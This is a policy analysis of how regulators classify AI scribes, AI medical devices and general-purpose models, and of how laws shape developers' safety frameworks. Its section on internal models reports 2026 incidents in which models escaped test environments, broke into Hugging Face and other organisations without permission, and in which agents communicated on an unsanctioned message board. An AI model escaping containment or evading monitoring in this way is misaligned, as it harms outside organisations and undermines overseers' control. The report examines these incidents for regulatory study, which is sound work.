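1. Stop supplying it until the TGA has approved it and entered it in the national register.
2. Remove the functions that make it a device.
3. Use the exemption for decision support, if the scribe meets the conditions.
4. Apply for registration and keep supplying only the parts that are not a device in the meantime.

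The second option is to relabel the product with the regulator's approval, which is much quicker than registration. The TGA suggested this at the start in *Digital Scribes*, the form on which suppliers described their products. Relabelling is good for safety if nobody has tested the product's suggestions, since it ends the risk at once. But the product may then never go through the testing that would show whether its suggestions help doctors. The TGA can tell that a function has been removed, but it learns nothing about how well the function worked.

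The third option could be the most popular among firms that want their scribes to keep making suggestions. It exempts them from registration, though they must still meet the safety and performance principles. The agency seems aware of the temptation, because Harradine lists a systematic review of exempt decision-support software among its next projects.

In August, Duffy said the TGA was moving against suppliers that had sold scribes as unapproved devices, and that some action could follow within 12 months. The TGA can issue warning letters and infringement notices, seek court penalties, or pursue criminal prosecution. On that timetable, enforcement could continue until August 2027, so the strongest test of whether suppliers will remove functions or register them has just begun.

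Duffy also ruled out new legislation and said the agency would not make approval easier yet, because it first needed reliable feedback from products in use and suppliers lacked the systems to provide it. Better safety work would therefore be the condition for a lighter procedure, which reverses the usual order.

### What the suppliers said and did

When the TGA announced its focus on scribes in 2025, the best-known Australian suppliers welcomed it and said their own products were not medical devices. Thomas Kelly, chief executive of Heidi, told Information Age that its scribe had no features that made it a device and that the company would talk to the regulator if it added any. Akuru, which makes i-scribe, said the same of its product, though its medical director conceded that "some solutions do cross that line", referring to other companies' products.

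Other suppliers misunderstood when a scribe counts as a medical device. A representative of Best Practice, which makes software for GPs, argued in The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* that a scribe that recommends treatment is only "presenting you with options" and decides nothing. Under the TGA's guidance, suggesting treatment options makes a scribe a device, and the doctor's freedom to reject them matters only for the exemption. Misunderstandings like this support the agency's charitable explanation, and clearer guidance is an easy remedy for them.

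Some of what suppliers tell their customers now matches the regulator's position. *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes*, a page on Lyrebird Health's website, explains that a general disclaimer cannot override medical claims or functions. Customers can use that standard to judge Lyrebird's own product. The page does not show whether the product changed, and the reported results do not identify the eight scribes that probably count as devices.

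Heidi, meanwhile, has kept adding functions. Its earlier product only documented a visit, but in September 2026 it announced a version whose software agents act on the paperwork around the visit (Heidi, 2026). The company describes this work as administrative, which may well be accurate, since an agent that books a follow-up appointment the doctor has asked for makes no clinical decision. An agent that works out which follow-up the patient needs and arranges it without asking would be a device in both Britain and Australia under Example 8. The supplier controls the setting that separates these two kinds of agent and can change it with an update.

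NHS England expects scribes to move in this direction. In the July letter, it tells hospitals to prefer products that can connect to patient records, partly because it thinks scribes will eventually order medicines and diagnostic tests. The health service is therefore buying products that it expects to come close to or meet the definition of a medical device while it uses them. It asks hospitals to review any change of function that could alter a product's legal status, so a hospital may notice the change before the regulator does.

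The TGA has begun planning a similar review of health chatbots and intends to offer their suppliers much the same choice: disable the functions that make the product a device, or register it. A scribe can lose its diagnostic suggestions and still do the job doctors bought it for. But a general chatbot answers medical questions with the same model that answers everything else, so its developer has no separate function to switch off.

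## Does a stricter class bring safer products? Evidence from medical device registers

Australia's review of AI scribes could not show whether registration makes a product safer, because apparently no supplier had registered a scribe. Regulators' lists of devices already on the market include many more cases, which researchers can use to see how differently countries class the same products, and whether products in stricter classes have better evidence and fewer faults.

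### How far the lists diverge

*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) compared the two countries' public lists of AI devices as of 5 January 2026. The US list had 1,357 entries and the Australian list had 125.

| Class | US list | Australian list |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 25 (20.0%) |
| II (US); IIa and IIb (Australia) | 1,341 (98.8%) | 99 (79.2%) |
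| III | 16 (1.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |

Part of this gap comes from how the regulators compile their lists. The FDA builds its list from its own authorisation decisions, so it leaves out most Class I devices, which don't need authorisation. The TGA's list includes Class I devices, whose makers declare the class themselves. The totals are also not directly comparable because a new version of a product can add another entry to the US list. Without repeat entries, the US list has 1,063 products and the Australian list has 123.

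These shares do not show how the two regulators classed the same product. Rowe and colleagues found a US counterpart for 71 of the 125 Australian listings. If most of Australia's Class I listings are among the 54 without a match, the two countries may largely agree on the products listed in both. The dataset published with the study records each listing's class and whether it has a match, so researchers can check this pair by pair.

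Of the 71 matched listings, 56 appeared first in the United States and 15 in Australia. Reliance would encourage this order, since Australia accepts FDA decisions as evidence. But firms would probably start in the United States anyway because it is a much larger market. Even manufacturers based in Australia have 25 entries on the US list and only 12 on the Australian one.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 programs that analyse images of the eye, of which 35 were approved in the EU, eight in Australia and three in the United States. Eight were approved in both the EU and Australia. The review gives both classes for seven of these, and they are the same in every case. Two programs were approved in both the EU and the United States. Both are Class II in the United States, but in the EU IDx-DR is Class IIa and EyeArt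 is Class IIb.

The classes vary more within the EU. Programs that check retinal photographs for damage from diabetes appear there in Classes I, IIa and IIb. One likely reason is that some entered the market under the old directive, which was more lenient towards software. A count of European radiology products in *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* supports this: 58 of the 125 products with a known class under the directive were in Class I, compared with one of 80 under the new regulation. The change in EU law seems to have affected the class of this kind of software more than whether it was sold in Europe or Australia.

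### Apps without the approval they need

Approved devices are only part of the market. Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024), in *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*, looked for products that regulators had missed. In July 2023 they collected the most popular medical and fitness apps in five EU countries and kept the 69 health apps that used game features such as points or badges. Expert reviewers judged how EU law would treat each one, and a US expert did the same under US law for the 63 that were also available in the US.

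| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Apps assessed | 69 | 63 |
| Devices, or possibly devices | 37 (53.6%) | 51 (81.0%) |
| On the market without the approval needed, or possibly so | 31 (44.9%) | 7 (11.1%) |

US law treated more of the apps as medical devices but imposed fewer requirements on them. The expert put 41 of the 51 American devices in Class I, where makers can usually sell without a review or the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. Apps were therefore less likely to be on the market illegally in the United States.

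The gap between 81.0% and 53.6% may partly reflect who judged the apps. The EU reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.40 on whether an app was a device and 0.33 on its class. The US figures are based on one person's judgment. If specialists applying the same law to the same app disagree this often, a small developer could easily reach the wrong answer in good faith.

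Some of the unapproved apps were dangerous. One offered an "AI doctor" built on the language model GPT-4, charged users in-app currency to send messages, and gave wrong or harmful advice when the researchers tested it. Some EU reviewers thought it belonged in Class III, while the US expert chose Class II. Their disagreement had no practical effect, because the app was on sale without approval.

All seven approved apps had published peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, compared with two of the other 62. This is the clearest link between a device label and evidence in any of these studies, but it does not show which came first. Approval may have forced firms to produce evidence, or firms that already had evidence may have been the ones that applied. About half of the 62 were not devices under EU law, so their makers were not required to prove that they worked.

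### Evidence before sale

Among approved products, the class number predicts little about published evidence. According to the tables in the review by Ong and colleagues, two of the ten eye programs in the EU's Class I and four of the 23 in Class IIa had no published study. Four programs in Class I and 11 in Class IIa had either a prospective study, which collects new data instead of reusing old images, or results from routine use. These shares are similar, although Class IIa normally requires an outside assessor and Class I does not. Makers may have given assessors unpublished studies.

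The clinical evidence for these products depended more on where they were approved than on their risk class. All three eye programs on the US market had gone through prospective trials at several clinics, while several EU approvals under the new regulation relied on old data. Yet the US programs are only in Class II. Ong and colleagues suggest that the trials resulted from FDA's procedure for new types of device, which requires more than the usual comparison with an existing product.

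American rules also produced evidence about products that Europeans were already using. IDx-DR received EU approval in 2013 and US authorisation in 2018, and EyeArt received them in 2015 and 2020. The trial results are public, so European clinics can read them too.

In the United States, the approved uses of all three programs also name the cameras that clinics may use with them, and FDA expects makers to test the software again before adding another. Ong and colleagues found no such limit in the EU or Australia, although some programs perform differently on different cameras. So patients outside the United States could benefit from the firms' testing of IDx-DR and EyeArt, but the limit on cameras did not protect them.

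Most US devices did not face trials like these because they went through clearance, the usual Class II review. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates that very few have evidence that patients did better. Class II therefore includes both programs with careful trials and programs with almost no clinical evidence.

In the EU, a stricter law coincided with more evidence and fewer new products. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) counted peer-reviewed studies of radiology AI sold in Europe. In 2020, 36 of 100 products had at least one study, and in 2023, 66% of 173 products did. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share rose from 39% to 81%. The number of new products fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021, when the stricter device regulation took effect, and to four in 2022.

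Supporters and critics of strict classes can both cite these figures. The law may have pushed firms to publish, but products also gain studies the longer they are on the market. The fall in launches may show that certification became too slow and expensive, but Antonissen and colleagues also blame a crowded market that was losing investors' interest. Some firms probably hurried to certify products under the old directive, which would inflate the count for 2020 and reduce the later ones.

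### Recalls

In the United States, a recall can be a correction to a product as well as its removal, which is why many recalls of AI devices are software fixes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for type of company, year and medical specialty.

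A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. Firms recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. After adjustment for about 30 other characteristics, a typical device's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Much of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the devices. For example, software sold together with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone.

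These results suggest that clinical testing before sale may prevent some recalls, but they do not show the effect of risk class. Nearly all US AI devices are in Class II, which leaves almost no variation in class to study, and Ren and colleagues left the question for later research.

The causes of recalls give some support to testing before sale. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that half of 162 recalls were due to the design of the software or the device, which a regulator could check before sale. But in the study by Ren and colleagues, problems with how people used the devices were among the strongest predictors of a recall. These problems may appear only in ordinary clinics, where regulators would miss them if a strict class required scrutiny only up to approval.

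### Why strict classes can look worse

A comparison of recalls across classes seems to favour lighter regulation. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,556 US devices of all kinds that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, firms had recalled 27.1% of those approved through the Class III procedure and 10.7% of those cleared through the usual Class II procedure. The risk of the most serious recalls was more than seven times as high in the Class III group.

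Regulators put a product in Class III because its failure could kill someone, as with a pacemaker. That danger also leads to the recalls, so strict review almost certainly did not make those devices more dangerous. Comparing AI systems across classes raises the same problem. A cancer detector in a high class may cause more serious incidents than a scheduling tool in a low one, however well its maker tested it.

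Strict regimes also record a larger share of the faults that occur. As an invented example, suppose a product causes 50 faults a year in a country where firms must report them and 100 in a country where reporting is voluntary. If the first regulator hears about 80% of the faults and the second about 10%, their databases will show 40 faults and 10, so the safer country will look four times as dangerous.

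Even in the United States, where manufacturers must report adverse events, the records are poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have reported more diligently, so the count does not show that these were the worst devices. None of the reports gave the place of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for devices in general.

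The reporting forms are better suited to machines that break than to software that slowly becomes less accurate. A program may work well on the patients in its training data and badly on those at a particular hospital, without any single event that looks like a malfunction. Software outside device law, such as a general chatbot, leaves even fewer records of its failures.

The type of company can distort the figures too. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the AI devices in their study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suspect that investors press these companies to launch early. But listed companies may also have more customers and better systems for finding faults, in which case some of the recalls reflect good safety practice.

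### When the class changes and the device does not

The effect of the label is easier to see when a regulator reclassifies an existing type of device. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses the same difference-in-differences method as the mortgage study to compare device types that FDA moved to a lower class with similar types whose class did not change. FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, replacing full approval with the lighter review. It moved a larger group from Class II to Class I, which usually ended review before sale.

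The move from Class III to Class II more than doubled the number of patents and new devices. Serious adverse events showed no consistent change, though hospitalisations may have risen. After the move from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than expected from the comparison groups, and prices for outpatient procedures using the devices fell by about a third.

Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to the courts. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many manufacturers a defence against injury claims, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which could not escape damages by going bankrupt. In 2015, FDA lightened the rules for another group of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve. On this account, the lighter class helped because the threat of lawsuits replaced the review.

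The result seriously challenges the idea that stricter is always safer, but it does not transfer easily to AI. FDA chose to reclassify device types it already considered low-risk for their class, and Rogers measures safety with the same adverse event database whose gaps Babic and colleagues describe. The economist Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the adverse event results for the first kind of move mixed and somewhat noisy. Rogers also finds that a lighter class is safer only for old technologies. The estimated effect on the share of serious events became favourable after about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to II, and after about 63 years for moves from Class II to I. Most AI software is far younger than that. FDA's 2026 policy of not enforcing device law against some decision support software gives makers similar relief without those decades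 of experience.

Evidence from heart stents, by contrast, supports stricter testing. Before the EU tightened its device law, it required less testing of stents than the United States did. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to weigh what doctors learn from longer trials against the harm of making patients wait. They found that the American requirements were close to the best balance and that the EU would gain from more testing. In a summary for the LSE business blog, they estimated that the ideal trial would be at least 16–17 months longer than under the old EU rules, and cautioned against applying the result carelessly to other products.

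The two findings are compatible. Testing is more useful for a new and risky implant, whose faults nobody yet understands, than for a simple device with a long record. Diagnostic AI is usually less dangerous than a stent, but like a new implant it has no long record, and doctors cannot judge its accuracy by looking at it. That is a reason to gather evidence from real patients before wide use, but not to impose every requirement of a strict class, because doctors may learn nothing from a longer technical file.

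Delay can also harm patients. Diabetic eye disease is a leading cause of preventable blindness, and early detection can save sight. Americans waited five years longer than Europeans for IDx-DR. The program they got had been tested in a proper trial, but some people probably missed an early diagnosis because of the wait.

### A cleaner comparison

A study that isolates the effect of classification would follow one version of one product that is in a strict class in one country and a light class in another. Researchers would compare, for each country, the firm's tests on local patients, limits on use, monitoring, and speed in correcting faults. They would count harm per patient, not per report, and have the same reviewers look for it in both countries, so that differences in the regulators' records did not distort the result.

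Even this design can mislead if a firm builds one version to the strictest rules, because patients in the lenient country then also get the better-tested product. The two countries would look equally safe, and researchers might conclude that the stricter class had no effect when it had improved the product everywhere. To avoid this mistake, they would also need a group of similar products sold only in countries with the lighter class.

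Such groups may be small. Only two of the 36 eye programs had approval in both the EU and the United States. In an older comparison, *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014), only seven of 27 newly approved European heart devices also had FDA approval.

The EU's own transition offers a better opportunity to study this question. Some software that entered Class I under the old directive will have to meet the new regulation by the end of 2028, often in the stricter Class IIa. Britain still applies the directive's scheme, so comparable programs sold only there can stay in Class I. Researchers could measure testing, monitoring and faults in both groups before and after the change. They would have to start soon, because they cannot reconstruct the earlier years from public records. FDA publishes a summary of the evidence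 for the devices it authorises, but the EU does not. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites an e-mail in which a notified body explains that it works on the manufacturer's behalf and regards the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

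## Does one model get one set of safety practices? Evidence from general-purpose models

General-purpose models are easier to compare across countries than medical devices, because researchers struggle to find the same device on two registers. A developer often sells one model in most of the world within days, so the same weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) fall under several laws at once. If firms ever build one product to meet the strictest country's rules, they should do so with these models, because a second training run is so expensive.

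### One model, six legal tests

Most of these laws classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it worldwide.

| Rules | Trigger | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, and able to generate text, speech, images or video | Covered |
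| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Covered, at five times the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Not covered, at half the threshold |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two figures | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus tests of how advanced and how risky the system is | Outside the safety duties |
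| China, generative AI measures | A service to the public that can shape opinion; no compute figure | Covered if the public there can use it |

The EU's lower figure comes from guidelines summarised by EUbusiness, and the higher one from the AI Act itself. The American figures come from the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from the amended New York bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

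In the EU, the compute threshold does not always determine a model's classification. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, partly because of its reach. It presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. South Korea, by contrast, uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

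An update can move the example model into a new class. California and New York count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If the developer adds 6 × 10^25 operations of further training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model meets both states' definitions. The developer then also takes on the heavier duties because of its revenue.

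The rules differ when another company does the extra training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the EU guidelines if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 instead counts the computing power the company itself used or intends to use, so a firm that downloads a model above the threshold and fine-tunes it with little compute is probably not a "frontier developer".

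Compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters in use by the training tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open model of December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was among the strongest open models of its time, yet this is only a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American models by mid-2026. A capable model from an efficient developer can therefore stay below every compute threshold that brings safety duties. It would still count as a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Chinese rules would cover it whatever its size because they apply to the service.

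### What each class requires

| Rules | Safety framework | Evaluations | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Signatories of the Code of Practice write one and send it to the AI Office | Required, including adversarial tests | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The Code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions |
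| California | Public, and the developer must follow it | Summaries published at release | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The framework must cover the use of third parties; no compulsory audit |
| New York | Public, and the developer must follow it | Summaries published at release | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California |
| South Korea | A risk management system | Risk assessment, with results sent to the science ministry | No fixed deadline | None |
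| China | None by that name | Security assessment before launch | Duty to report illegal content, no fixed deadline | Regulators question the model themselves |

The American rows cover large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts when it releases a model, but it does not need a framework. The EU's basic general-purpose class has even lighter safety requirements. It requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but no tests for dangerous abilities.

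No regime is the strictest on every point. The EU has the lowest compute threshold, New York has the shortest general deadline, and California was the first to require publication. According to a California State Senate press release, companies in the EU disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. California's disclosures are less detailed, but anyone can read them. Obeying one set of rules therefore does not mean obeying the other, so they are not what Frankenreiter calls "nested" in the privacy studies. But they rarely conflict, and a company can write one detailed document for Brussels and publish a shorter version for California.

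The two American laws are nearly identical. Hochul had objected that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes two of the largest states as having largely converged. Because lawmakers aligned the laws, firms did not have to choose between one set of safety practices and two.

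Small differences remain between the California and New York laws. California requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement listing owners and contacts, and it charges them for the cost of supervision. Its financial regulator can write further rules, so the differences could grow. New York's final law dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

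Both states can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if the federal one is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of every report.

The penalties differ much more than the duties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €600 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's is $1 million per violation. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

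### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover every general-purpose model, but its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists the signatories.

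| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Absent from the list | Every Chinese developer |

Meta complained that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025), but the Act still binds it. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, which is the most demanding one for a developer of large models. It declined the chapters on copyright and documentation, accusing the drafters of "overreach", according to TechInformed, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's obligations in those areas.

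Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence of a company's safety practice, because companies have good reasons to sign whether or not they plan to change anything. Signatories gain legal certainty that other companies lack, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

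The advantage in scrutiny has been modest so far. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers in the EU, reads the questions as a sign that the office expects every provider either to have signed the Code or to have met its three chapters in some other way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

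### One framework or several

The large developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. In these documents, the developers name dangerous abilities, set levels at which a model counts as having them, and promise safeguards at each level.

| Company | First framework | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Numbered AI Safety Levels |
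| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | "High" or "Critical" capability |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
| xAI | Draft risk framework, February 2025 | Scores on tests of refusal and honesty |

All five apply to a model wherever its users live, as we would expect if safety practices were converging. But they cannot replace the legal documents, because the laws do not list the same dangers. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The EU Code covers similar ground and adds harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

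OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, a few months before it signed the Code. Its public framework alone could not satisfy the Code, so OpenAI needed either an additional assessment or a second document for Europe. Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework for all its models in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The timing suggests that the Code influenced the change, though Google may have planned it earlier.

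Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own statutory framework, so every promise in that framework becomes enforceable. A company can revise its more ambitious promises more freely if it keeps them in another document. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, but any developer under these laws has the same incentive to promise less in the enforceable document.

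Outsiders cannot check whether the European and American documents match. The Code's signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but must publish summaries only where this helps manage systemic risk. The AI Office is probably the only body that could compare a company's European documents with its Californian ones.

### Where release dates and safeguards differ

Developers usually release a model everywhere at once and vary the functions around it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, and Europeans got it in the same rollout as Americans. The EU's strict classification of the model did not delay its release there. Three weeks before that launch, when the duties had not yet begun, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which lets a model operate websites for a user, but left out the European Economic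 Area and Switzerland until later.

Anthropic's chatbot app is a partial exception. It launched in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but did not reach the EU until May 2024. The AI Act had not yet entered into force, so its classes cannot directly explain the delay. Meta's image-processing Llama models remain the clearest case of a model with different legal terms in Europe, because their licences exclude EU developers.

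Companies withhold their models most completely in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots to the public there, so they never register them, and Chinese users rely on the protections in domestic models. Registration rules are one barrier, but OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access for their own security and commercial reasons.

In the other direction, Chinese rules have affected models used abroad. Chinese developers train models to avoid topics that the government censors, then publish the weights for anyone to download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove this behaviour before offering it to customers. Part of the compliance was evidently in the weights, so it also reaches users outside China. Siegmann and Anderljung's point about the fork applies here too, because a rule spreads further when developers comply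 through training than when they use a filter.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in every country, as one would expect for a danger that crosses borders. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build such a weapon. No law required the protections at the time.

Filters on offensive content are easier to vary by country. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people, X announced two limits on xAI's Grok. It would stop users in every country from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account. It would block the generation of such pictures only in places where they are illegal.

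### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's duties on general-purpose models generally begin when a developer places a model on the market, while California's begin earlier. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a large enough model or started to. A large developer's framework must cover risks from using models internally, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Only the public transparency report is tied to a model's release. According to the legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an Illinois act goes further by listing development itself as a trigger and requiring a yearly third-party audit.

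Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this difference important. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

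In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Both companies signed the Code in full, but that will not have protected them from investigation if the Commission goes ahead.

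Both incidents pose a legal problem because they happened during tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those activities. Huxiu's commentary argues that, taken together, the definitions of "model", "provider" and "placing on the market" mean the duties on testing, security and incident reports apply only once a model is released. Lawyers whom Constantin cites agree that the exemption keeps the Act from covering testing.

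The Commission has several possible answers. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the agents' contact with real systems amounted to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act's exemption does not cover. This argument looks weak because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an escape is not deliberate.

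The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a stronger argument. They treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an internal model shares its pretraining with one already on the market, the duties on the released model may also cover the internal one. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, which implies that other models took part. Whether the duties applied could therefore depend on whether any of those models was on the market or related to one that was. However, the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, which a court could reject.

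Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. A recital of the Act partly supports her. Under the recital, a developer's own model is not treated as on the market only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might fail this test, while one that exists only to be studied would probably pass.

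A law that covers a model may not cover every incident involving it. The narrow American definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in does not seem to fit either. It might fit the last category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. But the category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and lawyers could dispute what a hacking test is designed to elicit.

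The EU Code is broader here and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. So California's law clearly covers an unreleased model, though perhaps not this kind of incident. The EU's rules do cover such incidents, but they may not apply when the model is unreleased.

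The outcome will also affect what firms disclose. Both companies made their incidents public and now face the first reported investigations under these rules. If the research exemption is broad, the next developer whose agents escape may keep quiet and have a good legal argument for doing so. If it is narrow, developers will have to treat large internal tests as regulated activity, and some may move them to a time or place they think the Act does not cover.

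Huxiu's commentary cites safety experts who found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during tests in May and let training continue. If so, staff had a warning two months before the break-in, and a duty that starts at release would have come too late to make anyone act on it.

### Why the practices are so similar

The frameworks did not originate in law. The earliest appeared in 2023, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made them an industry practice. Developers may have hoped to shape future rules, since the EU was then negotiating its duties for general-purpose models. Law has clearly changed the documents' content and legal force. It led Anthropic to write a separate document and probably encouraged Google to add manipulation to its framework, and it allows two states to fine a company that ignores its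 own rules.

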